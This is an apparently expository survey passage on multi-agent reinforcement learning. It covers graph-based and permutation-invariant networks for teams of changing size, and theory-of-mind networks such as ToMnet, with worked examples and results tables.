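The network described earlier receives five other agents as one list of 40 numbers. A sixth agent adds eight more numbers, and the first layer has no weights for them. The usual solution is padding, where the designer sets a maximum, say eight agents, and fills the empty slots with a placeholder such as zero. The network can then accept a sixth agent, though not a ninth. It may still handle the sixth badly. If training never involved more than five agents and they filled the slots in order, the sixth slot always held zeros. Its weights then had no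 effect on the output, so training never adjusted them from their random starting values. Putting agents in random slots during training avoids this, but the network then has to learn the same thing separately for every slot.

Departures also cause problems. If agent 3 leaves and the later agents each move up one input slot, the network processes agent 4's position with the weights it used for agent 3's. A recurrent network's hidden state also mixes information about all the agents, so the designer cannot simply delete the part about agent 3.

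Networks that sum or attend over agents accept a group of any size, but they may perform poorly on sizes they weren't trained on. If a network trained with two teammates is given four, the sum can be larger than any its later layers received in training, so transfer to new team sizes has to be measured.

### Graph-based policy learning

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, study open ad hoc teamwork, in which teammates with unknown policies come and go without notice. Their system, GPL, has three parts:

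1. An LSTM follows each agent separately, using the same weights for all of them. Its hidden state for an agent is that agent's type vector. When an agent leaves, GPL deletes its vector, and a newcomer starts with zeros.
2. A relational forward model takes the type vectors as its nodes and predicts the probability of each teammate's possible actions.
3. Two small feed-forward networks estimate how much the agents' actions, alone and in pairs, add to the ego agent's future reward.

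GPL has no labels for the types, so it trains the LSTM using the errors of the other two parts. It trains a separate copy of the LSTM for each part so that their errors don't interfere.

The third part addresses a problem of credit. An ordinary Q-network attributes whatever happens to the ego agent's own action, even if a teammate did all the work. GPL instead estimates the value of a joint action a, which lists what every agent does in state s:

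Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s).

The first sum runs over all agents, including the ego agent, and the second over all pairs. The ego agent does not know what its teammates are about to do, so it weights each term by the predicted probabilities q. For its own action aᵢ, the expected value is

Q̄(s, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σⱼ E[Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)] + Σⱼₖ E[Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)],

where j and k now run over teammates only, and E is the average under q.

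Suppose the ego agent is considering a walk to a stag, and teammates B and C can each hunt or gather. GPL predicts that B will hunt with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.3. Its value networks give the following numbers:

- The ego agent's walk is worth −1, because it passes up apples.
- A teammate is worth 0 if it hunts and −1 if it gathers, because it takes apples.
- The ego agent and a teammate are worth 6 as a pair if both hunt, and 0 if the teammate gathers.
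- B and C are worth −2 as a pair if both hunt, because they may catch the stag without the ego agent, and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0.8 × (0 + 6) + 0.2 × (−1 + 0) | 4.6 |
| C | 0.3 × (0 + 6) + 0.7 × (−1 + 0) | 1.1 |
| B and C as a pair | 0.8 × 0.3 × (−2) | −0.48 |
| Total | | 4.22 |

Summing over the four combinations of the teammates' actions gives the same result: 0.24 × 9 + 0.56 × 4 + 0.06 × 4 + 0.14 × (−3) = 4.22. If walking to an apple is worth 3 to the ego agent and gains nothing from being paired with a teammate's action, its total is 3 − 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.48 = 1.62, so the ego agent hunts the stag. If B leaves, every term that involves B disappears. The stag's value falls to −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 and the apple's rises to 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, so the ego agent goes to the apple instead, although no network weight has changed.

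The formula also saves computation. With nine teammates and five actions each, averaging directly would cover 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations for each of the ego agent's actions, while the formula uses only 991 individual and pairwise terms.

These savings assume that teammates choose their actions independently, given the state and their types, and that the value splits into individual and pairwise terms. The second assumption fails if catching a stag takes three hunters, because no sum of individual and pairwise terms can equal a reward that appears only when all three hunt.

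### Three agents in training, five in the test

Rahman and colleagues used three games in which the ego agent sees everything. In level-based foraging, agents and objects have levels from 1 to 3, and agents can collect an object together if their levels add up to at least the object's. In Wolfpack, a capture takes at least two hunters next to the prey. Each hunter in the pack then earns a reward of twice the pack's size, but a hunter that stands next to the prey alone loses 0.5. Teammates in these two games stay for 15 to 35 steps, and each new one gets a randomly chosen policy. In FortAttack, the ego agent helps to defend a fort against attackers, and agents on either side drop out for a while when an opponent shoots them.

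Teams had at most three agents in training and at most five in testing. The policies were the same in both, so the test covers new team sizes and combinations but not new kinds of teammate.

All the networks in the table below receive type vectors from an LSTM. The padded network takes them as one list, and the attention network treats them as nodes of a graph. Two variants also receive the predicted actions as input. The table shows the Q-learning version of GPL. A second version, which chooses actions with some randomness, did slightly better in all three games.

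| Network | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded list | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| Padded list, predicted actions | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Graph attention | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Graph attention, predicted actions | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| GPL | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |

Foraging gives the clearest evidence that graph networks help with new team sizes. The padded and graph networks earned similar returns in training, but the graph networks did better in larger teams. GPL's lead over plain graph attention is small there, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

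In Wolfpack, plain graph attention scored less than half as much as the padded-list network. Adding predicted actions more than tripled the graph network's score but lowered the padded-list network's. A graph therefore doesn't guarantee good results in larger teams, and how much an agent model helps depends on the network that receives its predictions. GPL uses the same kind of agent model as the variants with predicted actions, but it puts the action probabilities into a formula that works for any number of teammates, so no network has to learn how to use them.

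The choice of training partners can matter more than the graph architecture. Rahman and colleagues also tested DGN, a graph-based method that trains a whole team together. When they placed one DGN agent among unfamiliar teammates, the agent scored lowest in all three games.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* calls the joint value model the main cause of GPL's higher returns. To explain GPL's success in FortAttack, the paper examines the pairwise terms for a defender that shoots an attacker within range. The average of these terms rose and fell with the ego agent's return during training (a correlation of 0.85). One network computes the terms for all pairs, so when a teammate shoots an attacker and the ego agent benefits, the estimated value of the ego agent's own shots also rises. The other networks would have to learn this from the ego agent's own successful shots,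 which are rare early in training. The explanation is plausible, but many quantities rise together during training, so the correlation is weak support for it. Training GPL without the pairwise terms would test it directly.

The same paper extends GPL to partial observability, where the ego agent has to infer whether an unseen teammate is still there. One extension uses an autoencoder much like LIAM's. Another keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles, about who is present and what they are doing. The particles were better at tracking whether unseen teammates existed, but the autoencoder achieved higher returns because it represented the state and the teammates' actions more accurately. The autoencoder also generalized better to new team sizes and unfamiliar teammates.

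### Fewer pairs and stricter values

GPL's designers chose its sum of individual and pairwise terms for convenience. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) interpret this sum by treating each agent as having a preference for staying in the current team. They show that GPL's joint value is the sum of these preferences over time. They also give conditions under which there is a policy that keeps the team stable, meaning that no agent gains by leaving.

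The conditions lead to two changes in GPL. Pairwise terms must be symmetric and cannot be negative, which would rule out the −2 for B and C in the example above. An extra training penalty also ties the individual terms to one another. One version of the resulting system, CIAO, keeps GPL's complete graph. The other uses a star, which pairs the ego agent with each teammate but does not pair teammates with each other. Using the star means assuming that teammates do not adapt to one another. With nine agents, the star has 8 pairs and the complete graph has 36.

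Wang and colleagues trained agents in foraging and Wolfpack with teams of at most three, then tested them with up to five and up to nine. CIAO with a complete graph beat GPL in most of these tests. The star graph tended to do better in smaller teams and the complete graph in larger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the ego agent in a large team has to influence some teammates through others. The star graph saves the most computation in large teams, so a designer may have to give up some performance to get that saving. But when the teammates' policies were partly or wholly new, the star graph transferred better than the complete graph.

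CIAO differs from GPL in both its constraints and its penalty, so its lead over GPL does not show which of them helped. Forcing the pairwise terms to be negative made results much worse, but that is a harsher change than lifting the constraint.

### How much training does invariance save?

GPL trains one agent to join a team it does not control. When a designer trains the whole team, invariance can also help the critic, a network that estimates how good the agents' joint action is. The critic guides the training of the policies, but the agents do not need it during play.

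In *PIC*, Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) replaced MADDPG's critic, which receives all observations and actions as one list, with a permutation-invariant graph network. They kept ordinary feed-forward networks for the policies. The table gives average rewards in cooperative navigation, where values closer to zero are better. For the middle column, they shuffled the agents during training to teach the feed-forward critic that the agents' order does not matter.

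| Agents | Feed-forward critic | Feed-forward critic, shuffled | Invariant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |

The difference between the feed-forward and invariant critics is statistically significant with six or more agents, but not with three (p = 0.19). Shuffling the order of the agents hardly helped, which is unsurprising because 15 agents can be ordered in more than a trillion ways. The two critics are about the same size with eight agents, but with 100 the feed-forward critic has 413,000 parameters and the invariant one has 46,000.

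Liu and colleagues trained new networks for each team size, so these results are about learning in large teams, not transfer between sizes. The graph critic also has built-in ways to relate agents to one another, which the feed-forward critic has to learn from scratch, and this difference may explain some of the gain.

MARC, a later graph critic from *Embracing Relational Reasoning in Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Utke, Houssineau and Montana, 2024), has a separate kind of edge for each spatial relation, such as "left of" or "adjacent". In a foraging task where eight agents had to collect one fruit, MARC scored 0.98 after a million steps, while none of the four other methods exceeded 0.03. By the end of training, however, MAAC, which has an attention-based critic, had reached 0.96, and MAPPO, a standard method without a graph, had reached 0.87, so the graph mainly sped up learning in that task.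 In a harder task with four agents and four fruits, the graph also led to a better final result, 0.88 against 0.53 for the next best method. These are averages over only three runs, and MARC's designers had supplied the spatial relations, which the other methods had to learn.

### Turning the battlefield around

Reordering the agents or rotating the scene changes the input without changing the problem. If every agent's position turns by 90 degrees, the best direction for each to move should turn by 90 degrees too. An ordinary graph network respects the symmetry under reordering but not under rotation.

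McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, start from a graph network that respects both. Each node has a feature vector, which rotation leaves unchanged, and a coordinate vector u, which rotates with the scene. Messages m depend on the distances between agents, and each layer updates the coordinates by

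uᵢ′ = uᵢ + C Σⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ) φ(mᵢⱼ),

where φ is a small network that outputs one number and C is a constant. The final coordinates give the agent's movement.

Before training, φ's output is zero on average, so the final coordinates are roughly the initial ones. An agent at (2, 0) therefore tends to move in the direction (2, 0), away from the centre, and this tendency gets stronger the further out it is. McClellan and colleagues multiply the first uᵢ by the output of another small network, which is also zero on average before training. The agent then starts by moving in random directions, and the network is still equivariant to rotation.

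McClellan and colleagues compared this network, E2GN2, with a feed-forward network and an ordinary graph network in five-against-five battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Playing as the Terran army, E2GN2 won 40% of battles after 1.25 million steps. The ordinary graph network needed 5 million steps to reach that rate, and the feed-forward network levelled off at about 30% after 10 million. With the Protoss army, E2GN2 reached 40% after 2.5 million steps, and the other two did not reach it within 10 million. The comparison left out specialised techniques that others use to improve training, so a carefully tuned feed-forward network might do better than the one tested here.

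In another test, agents trained only on battles that began on the left side of the map and then started on the right.

| Army | Network | Win rate, left | Win rate, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | E2GN2 | 57% | 55% |
| Terran | Ordinary graph network | 51% | 11% |
| Terran | Feed-forward | 33% | 12% |
| Zerg | E2GN2 | 35% | 32% |
| Zerg | Ordinary graph network | 40% | 7% |
| Zerg | Feed-forward | 21% | 5% |

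With the Zerg army, the ordinary graph network did best of the three on the familiar side, but it lost as badly as the feed-forward network on the unfamiliar side. Building a symmetry into a network helps an agent cope only with the kind of change that symmetry describes.

### From five agents to eight or ten

A network's output layer can also limit it to one team size. In StarCraft, an agent chooses which enemy to attack, so a sixth enemy adds a sixth attack action. A network that ends in an ordinary layer with five attack outputs can't select that action, even if its input accepts any number of enemies. McClellan and colleagues compute the score for attacking an enemy from that enemy's own node, so the network gains an output for each new enemy.

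They tested the networks from five-agent battles with other numbers of agents, without further training. The feed-forward network could not take part.

| Army | Network | 5 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | E2GN2 | 69% | 63% | 54% |
| Terran | Ordinary graph network | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Protoss | E2GN2 | 62% | 59% | 37% |
| Protoss | Ordinary graph network | 39% | 36% | 21% |
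| Zerg | E2GN2 | 36% | 31% | 18% |
| Zerg | Ordinary graph network | 28% | 25% | 15% |

Adding one agent lowered the win rate only slightly, but adding three lowered it by up to half. With eight agents, E2GN2 kept 78%, 60% and 50% of its original win rate with the three armies, and the ordinary graph network kept 71%, 54% and 54%. Rotation equivariance made the agents stronger at every team size but hardly changed how well they transferred. Bigger battles may also be harder, and a network trained with eight agents would have shown how much of the loss comes from changing the team size after training.

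SPECTra, Park and colleagues' system, also computes the value of attacking an enemy from that enemy's embedding. Its networks transferred well from five-against-five battles to ten-against-ten battles, even when the army changed from Terran to Zerg. Agents also learned better when the first 30% of training used the smaller battles than when all of it used the larger ones.

### Different roles and crowded graphs

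An invariant network treats agents as interchangeable apart from their features. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, half the agents are small and fast and the other half are big and slow, so they added two learned numbers to each agent's input to mark its group. With 16 agents, the invariant critic then scored −1,826 and the feed-forward critic −3,410. This works if the designer knows the groups in advance. GPL's type vectors can instead separate teammates by their behaviour, but a newcomer has not yet shown any behaviour from which to infer its type. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* predicts poor value estimates if the LSTM cannot identify the types, which could happen when a team's membership changes very quickly.

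The number of pairs grows with the square of the team's size, so a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. The evidence on whether a network needs them all is mixed. When Liu and colleagues linked each agent only to its six nearest neighbours, the reward fell from 10,239 to 3,163 in a chasing game with 15 agents, but hardly changed in navigation. In Park and colleagues' StarCraft battles of 20 against 20, however, a system with attention between all pairs learned much less well than SPECTra, which attends only from the acting agent's point of view and has less than a third as many parameters.

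The two networks have different jobs, which may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues' critic judges what the whole team is doing, while SPECTra's attention helps one agent choose an action. Park and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attention within their own system, in five-against-five battles, and their own kind did better. But the all-pairs version averaged its results over the entities, which may have lost information about the acting agent.

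A feed-forward policy can handle teams of different sizes if it receives only the nearest few agents. In Liu and colleagues' navigation task, each policy received the positions of its five nearest teammates, whether the team had 15 members or 200. The input has a fixed length without padding, and sorting by distance means it doesn't depend on the order in which the agents are listed. The policy gets no direct information about anyone further away, which matters little for avoiding a collision but could matter a great deal if a distant teammate is about to start a hunt.

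## What does a theory-of-mind network learn about the agents it watches?

GPL gives every new teammate a type vector of zeros, so its first predictions cannot reflect that teammate's habits. With recordings of the teammate's earlier games, a network could fit its predictions to those habits before the teammate's first move. ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), predicts what an agent will do next from recordings of the agent's past episodes and of the current episode so far.

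ToMnet only observes, taking no actions and earning no reward, and the agent it models is alone in its environment. It trains on millions of prediction problems, each about one agent from a large population. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn about a new agent from little data. It stores what the agents have in common in its weights and what is particular to the current agent in its embeddings.

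### Two embeddings and a query

The agents move on an 11 × 11 grid with walls and coloured objects. ToMnet receives each time step as a stack of maps that give the walls, the objects, the agent's position and its action. In its full version, it has three parts:

1. The character net processes each past episode separately. A five-layer convolutional network with 32 channels turns every time step into a vector, an LSTM with 64 units processes these vectors in order, and a linear layer outputs eight numbers. The character embedding is the sum over the past episodes, e = Σⱼ f(τⱼ), where τⱼ is the recording of episode j.
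2. The mental state net processes the current episode up to the previous step. It has another five-layer convolutional network, followed by a convolutional LSTM, which keeps a separate memory for every cell of the grid. A last layer outputs 32 numbers per cell.
3. The prediction net takes the current state of the grid, the mental-state embedding, and the character embedding copied into every cell. After five more convolutional layers, it splits into separate output layers for different questions about the agent.

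One output layer gives the probability of each of the five actions, and another gives the probability that the agent will take each object before the episode ends. A third predicts the successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend its time, with earlier steps counting for more. If the agent occupies cells A, B and C in turn and each step counts half as much as the one before, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the map assigns 57% to A, 29% to B and 14% to C. ToMnet predicts three such maps, each covering a different length of time ahead.

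ToMnet adds up the embeddings of past episodes, which applies the Deep Sets construction of Zaheer and colleagues to episodes instead of agents. The sum is the same whatever order the episodes came in, which suits an agent with a fixed character. If an agent gathered apples in its first two games and hunted stags in the next two, ToMnet computes the same embedding as if the hunting had come first, so it cannot represent the direction of the change. The LSTM does preserve the order of events within an episode.

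The split between the two embeddings also assumes that mainly lasting traits carry over between episodes. Everything from past episodes has to fit into eight numbers with no spatial layout, which suits traits such as a preference for blue objects. The mental-state embedding has 11 × 11 × 32 = 3,872 numbers arranged like the grid, so it can record where the agent last saw the blue object. The assumption fits the experiments, because the agents' memories do not carry over between episodes. However, training only rewards accurate predictions, so the mental state net can also record a trait that the agent reveals in the current episode.

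The same division works for things without minds. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, adapted it to cars in a driving simulator, where mass is a lasting trait and tyre temperature a passing state. One embedding summarised the last 100 steps and another accumulated these summaries over time. After training on 42 cars, their network also accurately predicted the movements of 12 new ones. The name "mental state net" therefore describes the network's role in the design, and experiments are needed to find out what its embedding contains.

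### Random agents and the ideal estimate

The simplest agents ignored the grid and chose each move at random, with five fixed probabilities that differed from agent to agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration α controls how evenly an agent spreads its moves. They call agents drawn with the same α a species. With α = 0.01, almost every agent strongly prefers one move, while with α = 3, most agents make all five moves fairly often.

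The ideal estimate for this problem has a simple formula. If an agent has made N moves and n of them were "up", the probability that its next move is "up" is

P(up) = (α + n) / (5α + N).

How much one move reveals about an agent depends on the population it comes from. Before any observation, the probability that the agent's next step is up is 0.2 for both species. After a single step up, it is 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 for the near-deterministic species and 4/16 = 0.25 for the varied one. After five steps up in a row, it is 0.99 and 0.40, respectively.

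The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. Each network's estimates closely followed the formula, and each made its best predictions for the species it was trained on. A network trained on a mixture of both species also learned to infer which species an agent belonged to. If the two species are equally common, two steps up in a row make it 79% likely that the agent is near-deterministic, because the second step has a probability of 0.96 in that species and 0.25 in the other. A step up followed by a step left makes it 95% likely that the agent is from the varied species.

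The formula uses only counts, which a network can get by summing one suitable vector per move. Averaging the vectors loses the counts. One step up out of one move gives the same average as five out of five, although the ideal estimates for the varied species are 0.25 and 0.40. The character net in this experiment combined past moves with a convolutional LSTM instead, so it had to learn that their order was irrelevant. Rabinowitz and colleagues obtained similar results with many other architectures. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce near-ideal inference, but it does not show that summing was necessary.

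### Inferring what an agent wants

The next agents had goals. Each grid contained four objects, and an agent got nearly all of its reward from one of them. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01. The agents could see the whole grid and planned the best route.

After ToMnet had seen one complete episode of an agent's past behaviour, its predictions of the agent's next move, final object and route on a new map resembled what the agent did. In a harder version, ToMnet received only a single moment from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved as it received more moments. With no past moments, its predictions were still better than chance, because all the agents avoided wasted steps. For example, if walls enclosed an agent with only one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take that object whatever its preference. A character embedding of just two numbers was enough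 to group the agents by favourite object, even when ToMnet was trained to predict only the next move.

The researchers then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. For these greedy agents, the penalty for two extra steps equals the highest possible reward for an object, so they generally took the nearest one. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange on a new map from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again.

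That caution makes sense. Suppose 20% of agents are greedy and always take the nearest object, and an ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest a quarter of the time. If an agent takes the nearest object, the probability that it is greedy rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%, so one such episode is weak evidence of which object the agent likes. A long detour almost rules out greed.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger objected to the amount of training ToMnet used. It was trained on 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to see as many. The 32 million is the length of the training run, two million batches of 16 samples, and not the smallest number that would have worked. *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues,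 2022) lists early human biases towards faces, hands and the direction of someone's gaze, all of which help a child learn about other people. ToMnet lacks this head start and has to learn from scratch which parts of the grid matter.

### Three species of trained agent

Planning agents have no habits that the designer did not put there. For a less predictable population, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning. An agent earned 1 for reaching a star and 1 for then taking its preferred object, and taking any object ended the episode. There were three species:

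- Blind agents received only their previous action and reward, and had an LSTM. They could detect a wall only by the penalty for walking into it.
- Sighted agents without memory saw a window of 5 × 5 cells and had a feed-forward policy.
- Sighted agents with memory saw the same window and had an LSTM.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on another 120. For each set, they separately trained only 30 networks and made four versions of each network by swapping the objects in its input. ToMnet learned from past episodes alone to predict that a blind agent would keep walking until it hit a wall, that a sighted agent without memory would take whatever object it came across, and that a sighted agent with memory would explore in search of the star.

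They also trained versions without one or both of the embedding networks. In another test, they kept the full network but shuffled the embeddings, so that each agent got another agent's embedding. The table gives the prediction loss on new agents, where lower is better.

| Version | Next action | Objects taken | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental-state embedding only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
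| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

The action loss is logarithmic, as in LIAM, so a loss of 1.12 means the network typically gave the action that occurred a probability of 33%, and a loss of 0.73 means 48%. Assigning equal probability to all five actions gives a loss of 1.61, so predictions based on another agent's character were worse than guessing.

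The character embedding mattered most for predicting which object an agent would take, and adding the mental-state embedding lowered that loss only from 0.16 to 0.14. The mental-state embedding helped more in predicting the next action, plausibly because the current grid shows where a blind agent is but not which way it was walking.

The version with only the mental-state embedding had a loss of 0.83 when predicting the actions of familiar agents and 0.98 for new ones. With both embeddings, the losses were 0.72 and 0.73, so past episodes helped ToMnet generalise to new agents. But removing a network also removes the recordings it processes, so the ablation shows that both sources of information are useful, not that they need separate networks. Testing whether separate networks help would require comparing ToMnet with a single recurrent network that reads the past episodes and then the current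 one.

### Making the embedding readable

For the trained agents, an embedding of two numbers gave poor predictions, and the researchers could see no clear structure in an embedding of eight numbers. They then added an information bottleneck, the KL penalty from Papoudakis and Albrecht's variational autoencoder. It pulls each number in the character embedding towards a standard normal distribution, and its weight rises from 0 to 0.01 during training. They applied the same kind of penalty to the mental-state embedding.

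Four of the eight numbers then carried no information about the agent. Two distinguished the three species, and two distinguished agents by the object they preferred. For blind agents, the preference numbers stayed at the standard normal distribution, which is correct because a blind agent cannot act on a preference for an object it never sees.

The embedding also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. ToMnet's predictions for the two groups showed that one followed walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. This is good evidence that the embedding recorded real differences in behaviour, because no training label marked them.

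The original embedding may still have contained the information, since the predictions made from it were good and a linear probe can often detect a property that is hard to see in a plot. With the bottleneck, though, a researcher can notice a property without knowing in advance what to probe for.

### Sally and Anne on a grid

Psychologists use a story about two dolls to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally doesn't know about the move will say that Sally will look in the basket. Mao and colleagues write that children begin to understand false beliefs at three or four, but do so reliably only at five or six.

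Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test from the star task. Whenever an agent reached the star, the other four objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. An agent with a 5 × 5 window could see this only if it happened within two cells. If its preferred object was further away, the agent could not yet know that the object had moved.

In hand-built episodes, the agent saw its preferred blue object, walked to the star and could then turn back. The measure was the relative reduction in the probability of turning back after a swap moved the object. Swaps the agent could see reduced this probability sharply, and swaps out of its view did not change it. ToMnet received the whole grid, including the swap, yet it predicted the same pattern, with an agent that had not seen the swap going back to where the object used to be.

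The researchers then used randomly generated mazes and compared the agents' action probabilities with and without a swap. The agents did not react to swaps outside their view, but ToMnet's predicted reactions faded gradually with distance, so it overestimated how much distant swaps affected them. This suggests that ToMnet learned only roughly how far an agent can see. ToMnet also predicted that agents that missed a swap would later correct their course.

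After training on agents whose fields of view ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, ToMnet used an agent's past behaviour to infer how far that agent could see. It then predicted that agents with different fields of view would react differently to the same distant swap.

Most surprisingly, a ToMnet trained only on recordings in which no objects swapped places still made predictions about swaps that showed qualitatively the same pattern. The agents it modelled had learned to respond to swaps in their own training. ToMnet may have learned from ordinary episodes that agents head for objects they have already passed and search for those they have not.

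### Predicting what an agent would report

Behaviour reveals a belief only if the agent acts on it. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore gave the agents an extra output that estimated where each object was, with a probability for each of the 121 cells and one for "absent". They trained ToMnet to predict these estimates from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet learned that agents with narrow views are more likely to report outdated locations, though its predictions again changed gradually, not sharply, at the edge of an agent's view.

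With the bottleneck added, the character embedding separated agents by how far they could see. Blind agents and those with 3 × 3 windows were easy to distinguish, while agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows overlapped, probably because they behave similarly.

An agent reports its estimates through a separate readout of the memory that its policy also uses, and these reports do not affect its actions. ToMnet therefore learned to predict an agent's reports, which may not be what drives its behaviour. The method also needs the agent's actual reports as training labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not expect it to scale in this form, because people rarely state their beliefs so fully and nobody can predict another person's beliefs about everything.

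Training on beliefs may also add little to predictions of behaviour. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compares a network that predicts only another agent's behaviour with one that also predicts its beliefs. Predicting beliefs as well raised accuracy on behaviour by at most 1.9 percentage points, from 67.57% to 69.45% with 25 training maps. A network trained on behaviour alone may already learn most of the information that helps predict it.

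### Does passing the test require a concept of belief?

Rabinowitz and colleagues think an observer can learn that agents act on their own representation of the world simply by watching competent agents that see only part of it. They do not credit the false-belief result to any special feature of ToMnet, whose architecture they call "very straightforward". Their view remains an interpretation because they did not test other architectures on the swaps. If it is right, the result reflects the training data more than the benefits of separating character from mental state.

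Critics question whether ToMnet learned anything about beliefs. Aru and colleagues list the test among tasks that a network might solve with a shortcut, in this case a combination of positions and distances. For agents with 5 × 5 windows, a network could pass by ignoring any change more than two cells away. Aru and colleagues stress that this is a possibility and do not claim that ToMnet used such a shortcut.

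The experiment with different windows rules out a single fixed distance, but a network could still learn a typical distance for each kind of agent. Distinguishing this from belief tracking requires cases in which an agent knows about a change that is now far away. Suppose an agent discovers the blue object's new position after a swap and then walks five cells away. An observer that tracks beliefs should predict that the agent will return to the new position, whereas one that ignores distant changes would predict the old position. ToMnet predicts that agents correct themselves, which is some evidence against the simplest shortcut, but the researchers did not isolate such cases.

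Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin describe a replication, ToMnet-N, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). It predicted agents' routes accurately, including in a false-belief test, but they attribute this mostly to pattern recognition and targeted training, since about 10% of the training data covered false-belief scenarios.

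Targeted training cannot explain the original result, because ToMnet showed the same pattern when its training contained no swaps. ToMnet-N has no mental state net, the part of ToMnet that can record where objects were earlier in the episode, so ToMnet may not share ToMnet-N's failings. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin give no accuracy figures and describe no control that would separate pattern recognition from inference about beliefs.

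Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) treats matching people's answers as only one sense of the term. ToMnet meets that standard on its grids. To find out whether it does so by representing what an agent believes, Aru and colleagues recommend examining its internal activity with probes and ablations. They also note that people sometimes use shortcuts to predict others, so a network that uses one would still have something in common with human theory of mind.

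A researcher could edit the mental-state embedding, as Bush and colleagues edited routes in Sokoban, to include a false location for the blue object, then check whether ToMnet's predicted route leads there. If it did, the embedding would contain a record of where the agent expects the object to be, and the prediction would depend on that record. This result would still not establish a general concept of belief. Such a concept should also apply to unfamiliar situations, such as those in the tests modelled on infant studies that researchers later used with ToMnet-G, a successor to ToMnet.

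The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that ToMnet learned how an agent's limited view affects its behaviour and applied this to agents and swaps absent from its training. But all the mazes came from the same generator, and the test agents had been trained in the same way as the agents ToMnet learned from. ToMnet also received the complete grid, which is more than an observer would know in most real encounters, so it never had to work out what an agent might know that ToMnet itself didn't. Rabinowitz and colleagues name this as a challenge for future work.

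### Putting the observer on the team

In *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025), the observer, called the ego agent, is a member of the team. Its theory-of-mind network gets its information about teammates only from the ego agent's partial observations, and predicts a teammate's next action, aspects of its future behaviour, and which events it likes or dislikes. The network also takes the ego agent's preferences as input, because teammates behave differently with different partners.

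The ego agent's actions come from a second network, not from the predictions themselves. This network, a diffusion model, refines random noise step by step into a plan for the whole team. It receives the ego agent's preferences and the character and mental-state embeddings, which have eight numbers each. The ego agent follows the plan until events differ too much from it, then makes a new one. This gave about the same results as planning at every step, with about a third as many plans.

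Sequeira and colleagues ran their experiments in a two-player Overcooked kitchen. They defined seven roles, including a cook, a server and a follower that tries to stay close to its partner, and trained agents for all 21 pairs of different roles. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each pair as training data. One past episode of about 40 steps, together with the last ten steps of the current one, was enough for the network to reach its best accuracy in predicting the teammate's next action.

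They then paired ToMCAT with the trained agents for 500 episodes per condition. In one condition, the ego agent had four recordings of an agent in the same role as itself, working with that kind of teammate. In the other, it had no recordings and computed the character embedding from its observations in the first 100 steps of the episode. The table gives the average team reward, where each soup is worth 20. The last row is for pairs of reinforcement-learning agents without ToMCAT.

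| Information given to the planner | With recordings | Without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Target team reward | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Own preferences | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Own preferences and both embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement-learning pair | 42.0 (trained together) | 10.4 (partners chosen at random) |

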